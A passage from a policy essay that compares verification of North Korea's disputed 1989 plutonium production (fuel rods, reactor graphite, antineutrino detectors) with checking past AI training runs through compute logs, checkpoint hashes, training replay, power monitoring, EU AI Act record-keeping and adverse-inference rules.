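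The reprocessing waste was the other evidence, because its strontium-90, ruthenium-106 and cerium-144 go on producing detectable antineutrinos for years, even underground. If the waste from a full core was in the Radiochemical Laboratory, a detector 25 metres away would have picked it up at 2 sigma within 55 days. After a year, according to Christensen and colleagues, the detector would have measured the corresponding amount of plutonium to within 1.67 kilograms. The fence around the suspicious building nearby, which North Korea called a military site, would have kept the detector 80 metres from any waste, and detecting waste there would have taken more than ten years.

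These results depend on very few detected antineutrinos. At the rate Christensen and colleagues give, the detector at the research reactor would have caught about 14 in 200 days from a reactor running at 18 megawatts, and about 6 from one at 8 megawatts. The waste would have produced about 9 detections in a year. An error of 1.67 kilograms is hard to reconcile with that count. Nine detections from 8.8 kilograms of plutonium is about one per kilogram, and a count of nine typically varies by three by chance. An error of at least 3 kilograms seems more realistic, even for a detector that registers only antineutrinos.

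No real detector is like that. Cosmic rays knock fast neutrons out of surrounding material, and also create short-lived radioactive atoms inside the detector. Both can imitate the double flash. Physicists usually put antineutrino detectors deep underground for this reason, but an inspector would have to use one at ground level. Christensen and colleagues estimated the consequences:

| Measurement | Antineutrinos detected | False events per real one, from fast neutrons | False events per real one, from short-lived isotopes |
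|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor, from 20 m | 95,000 a year | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 MWe reactor, from the research reactor | 6 to 14 in 200 days | 260 | 1,050 |
| Waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory, from 25 m | 9 a year | 740 | 3,080 |

Ten real events could not be detected among 2,600 false ones, because the false count alone would vary by about 50 from one run to the next. The background would therefore have hidden the signal in the two measurements that bear on the first-core question. Several metres of earth over the detector would help, but not nearly enough by itself. The background estimates could also be too low, because the physicists extrapolated them from underground experiments with a formula that they say probably fails close to the surface.

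Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that detectors good enough for this did not exist in the 1990s or when they wrote in 2013. Their scenario assumes a detector at the research reactor from 1978, the year the physicists Borovoi and Mikaelyan first proposed monitoring reactors with antineutrinos. It also assumes that North Korea replaced the whole core. Replacing half would have roughly halved both the extra power and the waste, leaving a signal of about 1.6 sigma from the research reactor even without background.

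### Detectors since 2013

Christensen and colleagues expected help from physicists searching for the sterile neutrino, a hypothetical particle. Those experiments have to work within metres of a reactor with little shielding overhead, so they face similar background problems. Teams in the United States, Russia, France and Belgium were developing them, and most of the designs divided the detector into many small cells to make false events easier to recognise.

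One of these detectors, PROSPECT, has since recorded antineutrinos at ground level, less than ten metres from an 85-megawatt research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with a signal slightly larger than the background. This result makes direct monitoring of a nearby reactor much more credible than it was in 2013. It adds little credibility to the measurements that might have exposed a secret core, because each tonne of PROSPECT receives about 100,000 times as many antineutrinos as a tonne of detector at Yongbyon's research reactor would have received from the 5 MWe reactor.

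More recent proposals for Yongbyon would use detectors outside the buildings to confirm that reactors are shut down or running as agreed, a task to which they are better suited. This would help with a future freeze, but it cannot recover anything about 1989 because the antineutrinos from that year are gone.

### Comparing the methods

| | Selected fuel rods | Graphite | Antineutrinos |
|---|---|---|---|
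| Access needed | The reactor hall during refuelling, then the storage pond | Empty fuel channels in a shut-down reactor | A site and power supply outside the building |
| When inspectors can collect the evidence | Only as the rods come out | At any time while the graphite survives | Only while the reactor runs, or while the waste is still active enough |
| Information needed from the operator | Which positions received new rods in 1989 | Design data, and the plutonium in known fuel or a declared total | Design data, and roughly where any waste is |
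| Easiest way to defeat it | Mix up the rods | Refuse access, or replace or contaminate the graphite | Refuse the detector, or move the waste |
| Readiness | Measurement technique established, procedure untried | Full-scale test in 1997, no use in an agreement | Good for a nearby reactor, not for a distant one or for waste |

Christensen and colleagues rank graphite sampling as the most intrusive of the three methods, because inspectors drill into the core, and antineutrino monitoring as the least. The ranking would probably have made little difference in this case. North Korea objected to anything that would test its initial report, even simple wipe samples, and it would also have objected to an antineutrino detector in a container outside the building if the purpose was to find out what happened in 1989.

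Gesh calls the graphite method resistant to tampering because only neutrons can change the isotope ratios. That is nearly right for titanium but too strong for boron, since an operator who wanted to hide production could try to add natural boron to the graphite to make it look less irradiated. A little boron would be enough, because the American and French graphites that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt use as examples contain only 0.1 to 0.2 parts per million of it. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring several elements, because fresh boron would not alter the titanium or uranium ratios. Replacing the graphite would defeat all of these checks, but the operator would have to dismantle the core and hide hundreds of tonnes of radioactive blocks.

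An operator cannot shield antineutrinos but can still mislead a detector. North Korea could have kept the research reactor running all year, so that its antineutrinos masked those from the 5 MWe reactor. Christensen and colleagues describe how it could also have hidden plutonium production at the research reactor itself. Adding uranium targets to make plutonium would raise the reactor's power, which a detector would register, but the operators could turn the power back down and lose only about a quarter of the plutonium. The paper's main scenario does not include North Korean countermeasures, so its confidence levels apply only to an operator who does not respond to monitoring.

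Antineutrino monitoring has the advantage of collecting data before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A detector that had routinely monitored the research reactor during the 1980s would have collected evidence about the neighbouring reactor by 1992, and North Korea could not have taken back data already in Vienna. Graphite analysis does not require an inspector to be present when the plutonium is made, and the 1994 discharge left the graphite untouched. But North Korea controls access to the graphite, and each further run of the reactor makes the early years harder to reconstruct.

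## Lessons for records of past AI computing

An agreement to limit AI training could face a version of the first-core question, because the training that matters may have happened before anyone was checking. A developer trains an AI model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months, but the result is a file. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the owner can copy this file undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics chips. Inspectors who have no evidence of the training may never find the model.

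Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Inspectors would have to count any training done before they arrived, since a developer could otherwise do most of it early and keep the rest under the limit. They would also want to know whether a new member had left a finished model off its first declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. It separates checking what declared computing was for from checking that no undeclared computing took place, in known or hidden data centres.

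### Who holds the evidence

A compute log is the most direct record of past computing, because it lists which jobs ran on which chips, when and for how long. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights taken at intervals during training. A checkpoint can take up terabytes, so developers have an ordinary reason to delete old ones. Electricity suppliers and chip sellers hold cruder records, but the developer does not control their copies.

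| Record | Who controls it | Deleting or forging it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Data-centre operator | Easy for an administrator, unless someone else holds a copy or fingerprint | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips |
| Checkpoints | Developer | Easy to delete, harder to forge for a whole run | How the weights changed during training |
| Data records | Developer | Easy to delete or edit, harder to reconcile with genuine checkpoints | What the model learned from |
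| Power records | Operator and electricity supplier | Harder, because two parties have copies | How hard the site was working |
| Purchase records | Buyer, seller and shippers | Harder for open sales, easier through intermediaries | How many chips the operator could have had |

Companies do not normally keep logs for arms control. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's cloud service keeps some prompt logs for 90 days. Google does not log who accessed data unless the customer turns that logging on. These logs cover the use of finished models, and training logs may be kept longer. But the 1992 dispute was over events three years earlier, and by the time a similar dispute over AI began, logs like these would have been deleted.

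The IAEA rejected North Korea's records of the discharge because North Korea, the party under suspicion, had written them. Even a complete log of past AI computing has the same weakness if the party under suspicion wrote it.

### What 145 missing days would hide

Consider a data centre with 20,000 AI chips, each performing 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take

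$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 145\ \text{days}$$

If the operator has lost the logs for those 145 days, inspectors can work out that the site had time for one such run, but not whether it happened. The chips might have been used to train hundreds of small models or answer customers' questions, or they might have stood idle. Capacity accounting, which compares what the chips could have done with what the operator can show they did, sets an upper limit on the hidden work, but the lower limit is zero.

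Albright's calculation for the 70-day shutdown in 1989 had the same form. It gave the amount of fuel that North Korea had time to replace, and the answer depended heavily on the number of refuelling machines. For a data centre, the corresponding uncertainty is how efficiently the chips ran. Baker and colleagues put the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90, depending on the job, and say that training commonly reaches about 50. Shavit's figure for the theoretical speed of an NVIDIA H100 chip is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gives these results for 20,000 of them:

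| Share of theoretical speed | Time for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Most that 70 unlogged days could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 145 days | 4.8×10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| 50% | 116 days | 6.0×10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| 90% | 64 days | 1.1×10<sup>26</sup> operations |

The last row is an extreme case for training, in which 70 days would be enough for the whole run, just as a second refuelling machine would have made 70 days enough for the whole core. A shorter gap is also less reassuring if the operator could have done the rest of the run at another site.

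Partial logs narrow the range of computing that could have taken place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how operators could add up their declared and verified work to show that too little capacity was left for a violation. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have taken 1.5×10<sup>25</sup>.

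An honest operator can therefore look guilty. If the chips in the example managed only 3×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, complete and accurate logs for 145 days would account for 7.5×10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a quarter of the assumed capacity would seem to be missing. Inspectors could avoid this by assuming slower chips, but a cheat could then run the chips faster than assumed and hide the extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators to reach the assumed efficiency, or measuring the chips' power use and limiting how many calculations they may repeat.

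### Sealing the record in advance

Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves preserve evidence. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the work and copy the part of the model's weights then in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The chip would store the hash where the operator could not rewrite it, or send it to a server that the inspectors trusted. The operator would keep a training transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints.

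Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The operator would have to produce a training run that explained each hash. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which does not reveal the weights but stops the operator from substituting different ones later. The hashes have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the timing could briefly load innocent weights.

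Shavit's example uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. In a 145-day run, the probability that a particular chip recorded nothing would be

$$e^{-0.1 \times 145} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in two million, and the 20,000 chips would hold some 290,000 hashes between them. A single untouched chip could expose the run. Shavit estimated that inspectors could watch for runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations across ten million chips worldwide with 232,000 chip checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

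The plan needs chips with security features that many existing chips lack, and a way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed methods for proving how a model was trained, including inspecting chip logs, as needing research and development.

Developers can also commit to a training run before it starts by lodging a hash of the training data and settings, as Shavit suggested. A developer would find it hard to invent a false history that ends at the right weights before knowing what those weights will be. An earlier paper, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), used the same basic method. It proposed combining the hashes of all the training records into a tree and signing the hash at its root, so that an inspector can check one part of the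 record without receiving the rest. Working software exists for small jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains models on tables and images for an engineer, then signs and hashes the results so that a third party can detect later changes.

A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since lodging it, but the record may have been false from the start. It also covers only the runs that the developer chooses to register. In *SciCheck* (2026), researchers post a complete plan for a training run to a tamper-evident ledger, and verifiers later test whether they followed it. The researchers' earlier experiments stay off the ledger, which is reasonable for checking scientific results, but an arms-control inspector would worry most about the unregistered work.

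If the operator deletes a checkpoint, its hash shows that something is missing, but nobody can reconstruct the checkpoint from the hash. Inspectors therefore need to check regularly that the operator still has the files. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) reviews techniques for doing this with data in untrusted storage. The data's owner prepares questions that the storage company can answer only if it still has the data. Monthly questions would reveal a deletion within weeks, while other evidence might still exist.

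### Re-running parts of the training

Inspectors who have genuine checkpoints can test whether a training run happened as the developer described. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove which data produced a model. Repeating every run in full would take as much computing as the original runs, so the inspector repeats only some segments. For each segment, the inspector loads a checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

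The two will not match exactly, because small hardware variations affect the calculations. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch against how far the weights moved during the segment:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

Here *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> and *W*<sub>*i*</sub> are the developer's two checkpoints, *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the inspector's result, and the double bars denote distance. If the developer reported the segment honestly, the error should be small.

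The number of segments to repeat depends on how much of the run might be false. If 5 per cent of 1,000 segments are false, repeating 45 chosen at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance is about 36 per cent. Repeating 45 segments takes 4.5 per cent of the original computing, which is still a very large job for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

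Choi and colleagues found a test that takes less computation and can cover every segment. A model does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. In their experiments on GPT-2 and other small language models, the effect was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after the relevant data. If a developer claims to have used data that the model was never trained on, the expected jump in performance on that data is missing. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the run.

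The methods proposed by Choi and colleagues also require developers to fix the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise a developer could claim that the finished model was the random starting point and had never been trained. The researchers say their methods are not provably secure, and that an efficient test will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples.

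The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspector will repeat. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system for checking training that a customer has paid a provider to do. The provider first commits to all its checkpoints. A random draw then selects the parts that a committee will repeat, and the provider gets paid if all of them pass. The IAEA wanted to select the fuel rods itself for a similar reason.

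Re-running training can show that a declared model came from the declared data, but it cannot reveal a model that the developer left out of the declaration. It also fails if the developer has deleted the checkpoints.

### Records outside the operator's control

The obvious protection against deletion is to give someone else a copy. Developers will resist, because checkpoints and training data are among their most valuable secrets. A neutral body could hold encrypted copies, but if only the operator has the key, it can make the copies useless by destroying the key. Most recent designs instead give inspectors hashes and leave the readable files with the operator.

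*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this approach to network traffic. Devices on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers would hash all the data passing through. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later require the operator to put a random sample of the original traffic into an isolated computer inside the data centre. That computer would repeat the work and report only whether the work complied with the rules. An operator who could not produce the requested data would fail the test. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft for others to criticise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the hashing devices and leaves the problem of undeclared computers to other methods.

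How long the operator has to keep the original data matters as much as who holds the hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete sensitive data after as little as a few days if inspectors have found no discrepancy. That would suit continuous checking but would not help with a dispute like the one over 1989. The purpose of deleting the data early is to protect confidentiality, not to save money, since they estimate that storing the data costs only about 0.01 per cent as much as running a large model on it.

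Power measurements avoid some of the secrecy problem. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. He built a detector using only examples of permitted work, with no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Detectors built from examples of training can be easier to fool. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp was 97 per cent accurate on unfamiliar models, but caught only 48 to 88 per cent of training when it was disguised in one way that the examples had not included, until they added a second test.

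Kimpson's detector is also vulnerable because it needs a truthful recording of permitted work on the operator's chips. In one test, he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every sample of one type of hidden training without raising any extra alarms. An operator who can corrupt the first recording can therefore undermine all the later checks. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, a much smaller scale than a data centre with 20,000 chips.

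*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole site, though only in a mathematical model. Training makes the site's power draw rise and fall at a regular rate, but the modelled inference work does not. A meter taking 20 readings a second could detect this pattern. At four bytes per reading, 145 days of readings would fill about one gigabyte, so inspectors could easily keep the entire record in another country. An electricity bill gives only a total, so it could not replace these readings.

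Another option is to make training physically impractical. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which slowing the connections between chips hampered training much more than inference, and says the company Amodo has built a prototype limiter. If inspectors had kept such limiters under seal throughout the 145 days, the missing logs would matter much less.

Engineers have so far built and tested parts of a system, mostly for checking current activity. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) report, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated inspection code that each side could examine before it ran. This helps address secrecy concerns, but the code still needs records to inspect.

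### What European law requires

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training, such as the number of operations, along with the training time, the source of the data and the energy consumed. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories keep this documentation for ten years after placing a model on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. They give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

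These documents would be useful as declarations, but they are weak evidence that the declarations are true. Annex XI requires totals and descriptions but does not mention keeping the compute logs or checkpoints behind them. The energy figure may not provide a separate check either. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider who does not know a model's energy use may estimate it from the computing resources. If the computing figure is false, an energy figure derived from it will carry the same error and appear to confirm it.

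The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas like employment. Providers must keep technical documents for ten years. They must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless another law sets a different period. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that neither rule requires a provider to keep the exact model version or its weights available. An investigator could therefore have a ten-year-old description of a model but no copy of the model to check it against.

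States could not rely on the Act to find secret training, because it is a product law and not an arms-control treaty. The code's ten-year period starts when a company places a model on the market, which a government hiding a military model would not do.

### When missing records count against the operator

An adverse inference rule counts lost or destroyed evidence against the party responsible for it. Shavit compares refusing an inspection to refusing a financial audit and regards it as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

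The rule is meant to discourage operators from deleting logs. Suppose an operator's logs, if kept, would have an 80 per cent chance of leading to a conviction for illegal training. The operator gains by deleting them if the penalty for missing logs is less than 80 per cent of the penalty for illegal training. A small fine for poor record-keeping would therefore encourage serious violators to destroy the evidence and pay the fine. A heavy penalty removes that advantage and also gives honest operators a reason to keep backups.

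It will punish some of them anyway. Disks fail, staff make mistakes, and a hostile government might break in and erase a rival's logs to make it look guilty. How strongly a loss suggests guilt depends on how often innocent operators suffer one:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{v\,d}{v\,d + (1 - v)\,a}$$

In this formula *v* is the share of operators who are violating the agreement, *d* is the probability that a violator destroys the logs, and *a* is the probability that an honest operator loses them. As an illustration, take 5 per cent for *v* and 60 per cent for *d*. If one honest operator in ten loses logs, an operator whose logs are missing has a 24 per cent chance of being a violator, and punishing it for a violation would usually be unjust. If backups reduce accidental losses to one in 500, that chance rises to 94 per cent. An agreement should therefore require several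 independent copies of the logs before it attaches serious consequences to their loss.

The rule also has to specify which records operators must create. If it punishes operators for losing logs but not for failing to create them, they will be safer recording less. Privacy law complicates this, because it may require operators to delete some of their users' data.

Inspectors could limit the unfairness by inferring no more computing than the unlogged capacity allows. If an agreement gave each operator a training allowance, inspectors could deduct 4.8×10<sup>25</sup> operations for the 70 unlogged days at the site in the example. The operator would lose something valuable, but inspectors would not have to accuse it of cheating. This works less well for a complete ban because there is no allowance to reduce. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for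 clarification, then with closer investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the chips. They also consider partial penalties to prevent an operator from building up a large violation through many small, deniable ones.

Cankaya warns that a cheat will use malfunctions as cover if the parties dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if they treat every fault as a deliberate breach. He wants the parties to measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on a procedure for deciding what caused each one.

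Adverse inference works best against an operator who wants to appear compliant. Shavit's proposal explicitly assumes an operator who will cheat only if nobody can tell. North Korea in 1994 refused openly and accepted the suspicion, and the penalties imposed that June did not restore the evidence. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with a government that would rather be suspected than found out. Adverse inference could justify a response to that government, but the other governments still would not know whether it had a secret model.

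### How far the comparison holds

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. He lists North Korea among the cases in which inspectors detected something they were not primarily there to find. That is correct, but the inspectors could not then establish how much plutonium was undeclared. An AI inspectorate could also be good at finding contradictions but unable to resolve them.

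AI inspectors would have a much easier task in one respect. The IAEA had only one chance to record where each fuel rod had been, whereas a checkpoint can be copied exactly any number of times and hashed quickly. Two governments could seal the record immediately, even if they then argued for years about who may read it. The IAEA wanted a similar arrangement for the rods, but it needed physical control of them.

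Erasing a digital record may leave no trace. The graphite at Yongbyon kept a trace of every load of fuel, whatever the operators wrote down, but AI chips have no established equivalent. Baker and colleagues mention hardware wear only as a correction when estimating operations from power use, not as a way to count past work. Once an operator has wiped the logs and checkpoints, inspectors depend on what staff remember and on records already held by others, such as hashes, meter readings and invoices. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and regard whistleblower programmes as one of the few measures ready to use. A determined government might still keep its staff loyal or tell each of them very little.

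The link between the activity and the danger is also looser for AI than for plutonium. A given amount of fission produces a fairly predictable amount of plutonium, and the quantity needed for a bomb changes slowly. The number of operations needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, so a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could become too generous within a few years. Even if inspectors reconstructed past computing perfectly, they would still have to judge what the resulting model could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements which experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for rules about what models can do, but less serious for rules about the amount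 of training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, argues that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in older arms control. Its example is that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train medical models. The contrast is fair for chemical weapons but weaker for Yongbyon, where the reactor and the reprocessing plant both had civilian explanations.

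Baker's most practical lesson is to start early with a limited inspection system for AI that states can extend later, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The 5 MWe reactor had run for six years before inspectors arrived, and those were the years in dispute. Data centres are now also running before inspections have begun. Companies could lodge hashes of their logs and checkpoints today without revealing the contents, and inspectors could use the hashes years later if the companies had also kept the files.
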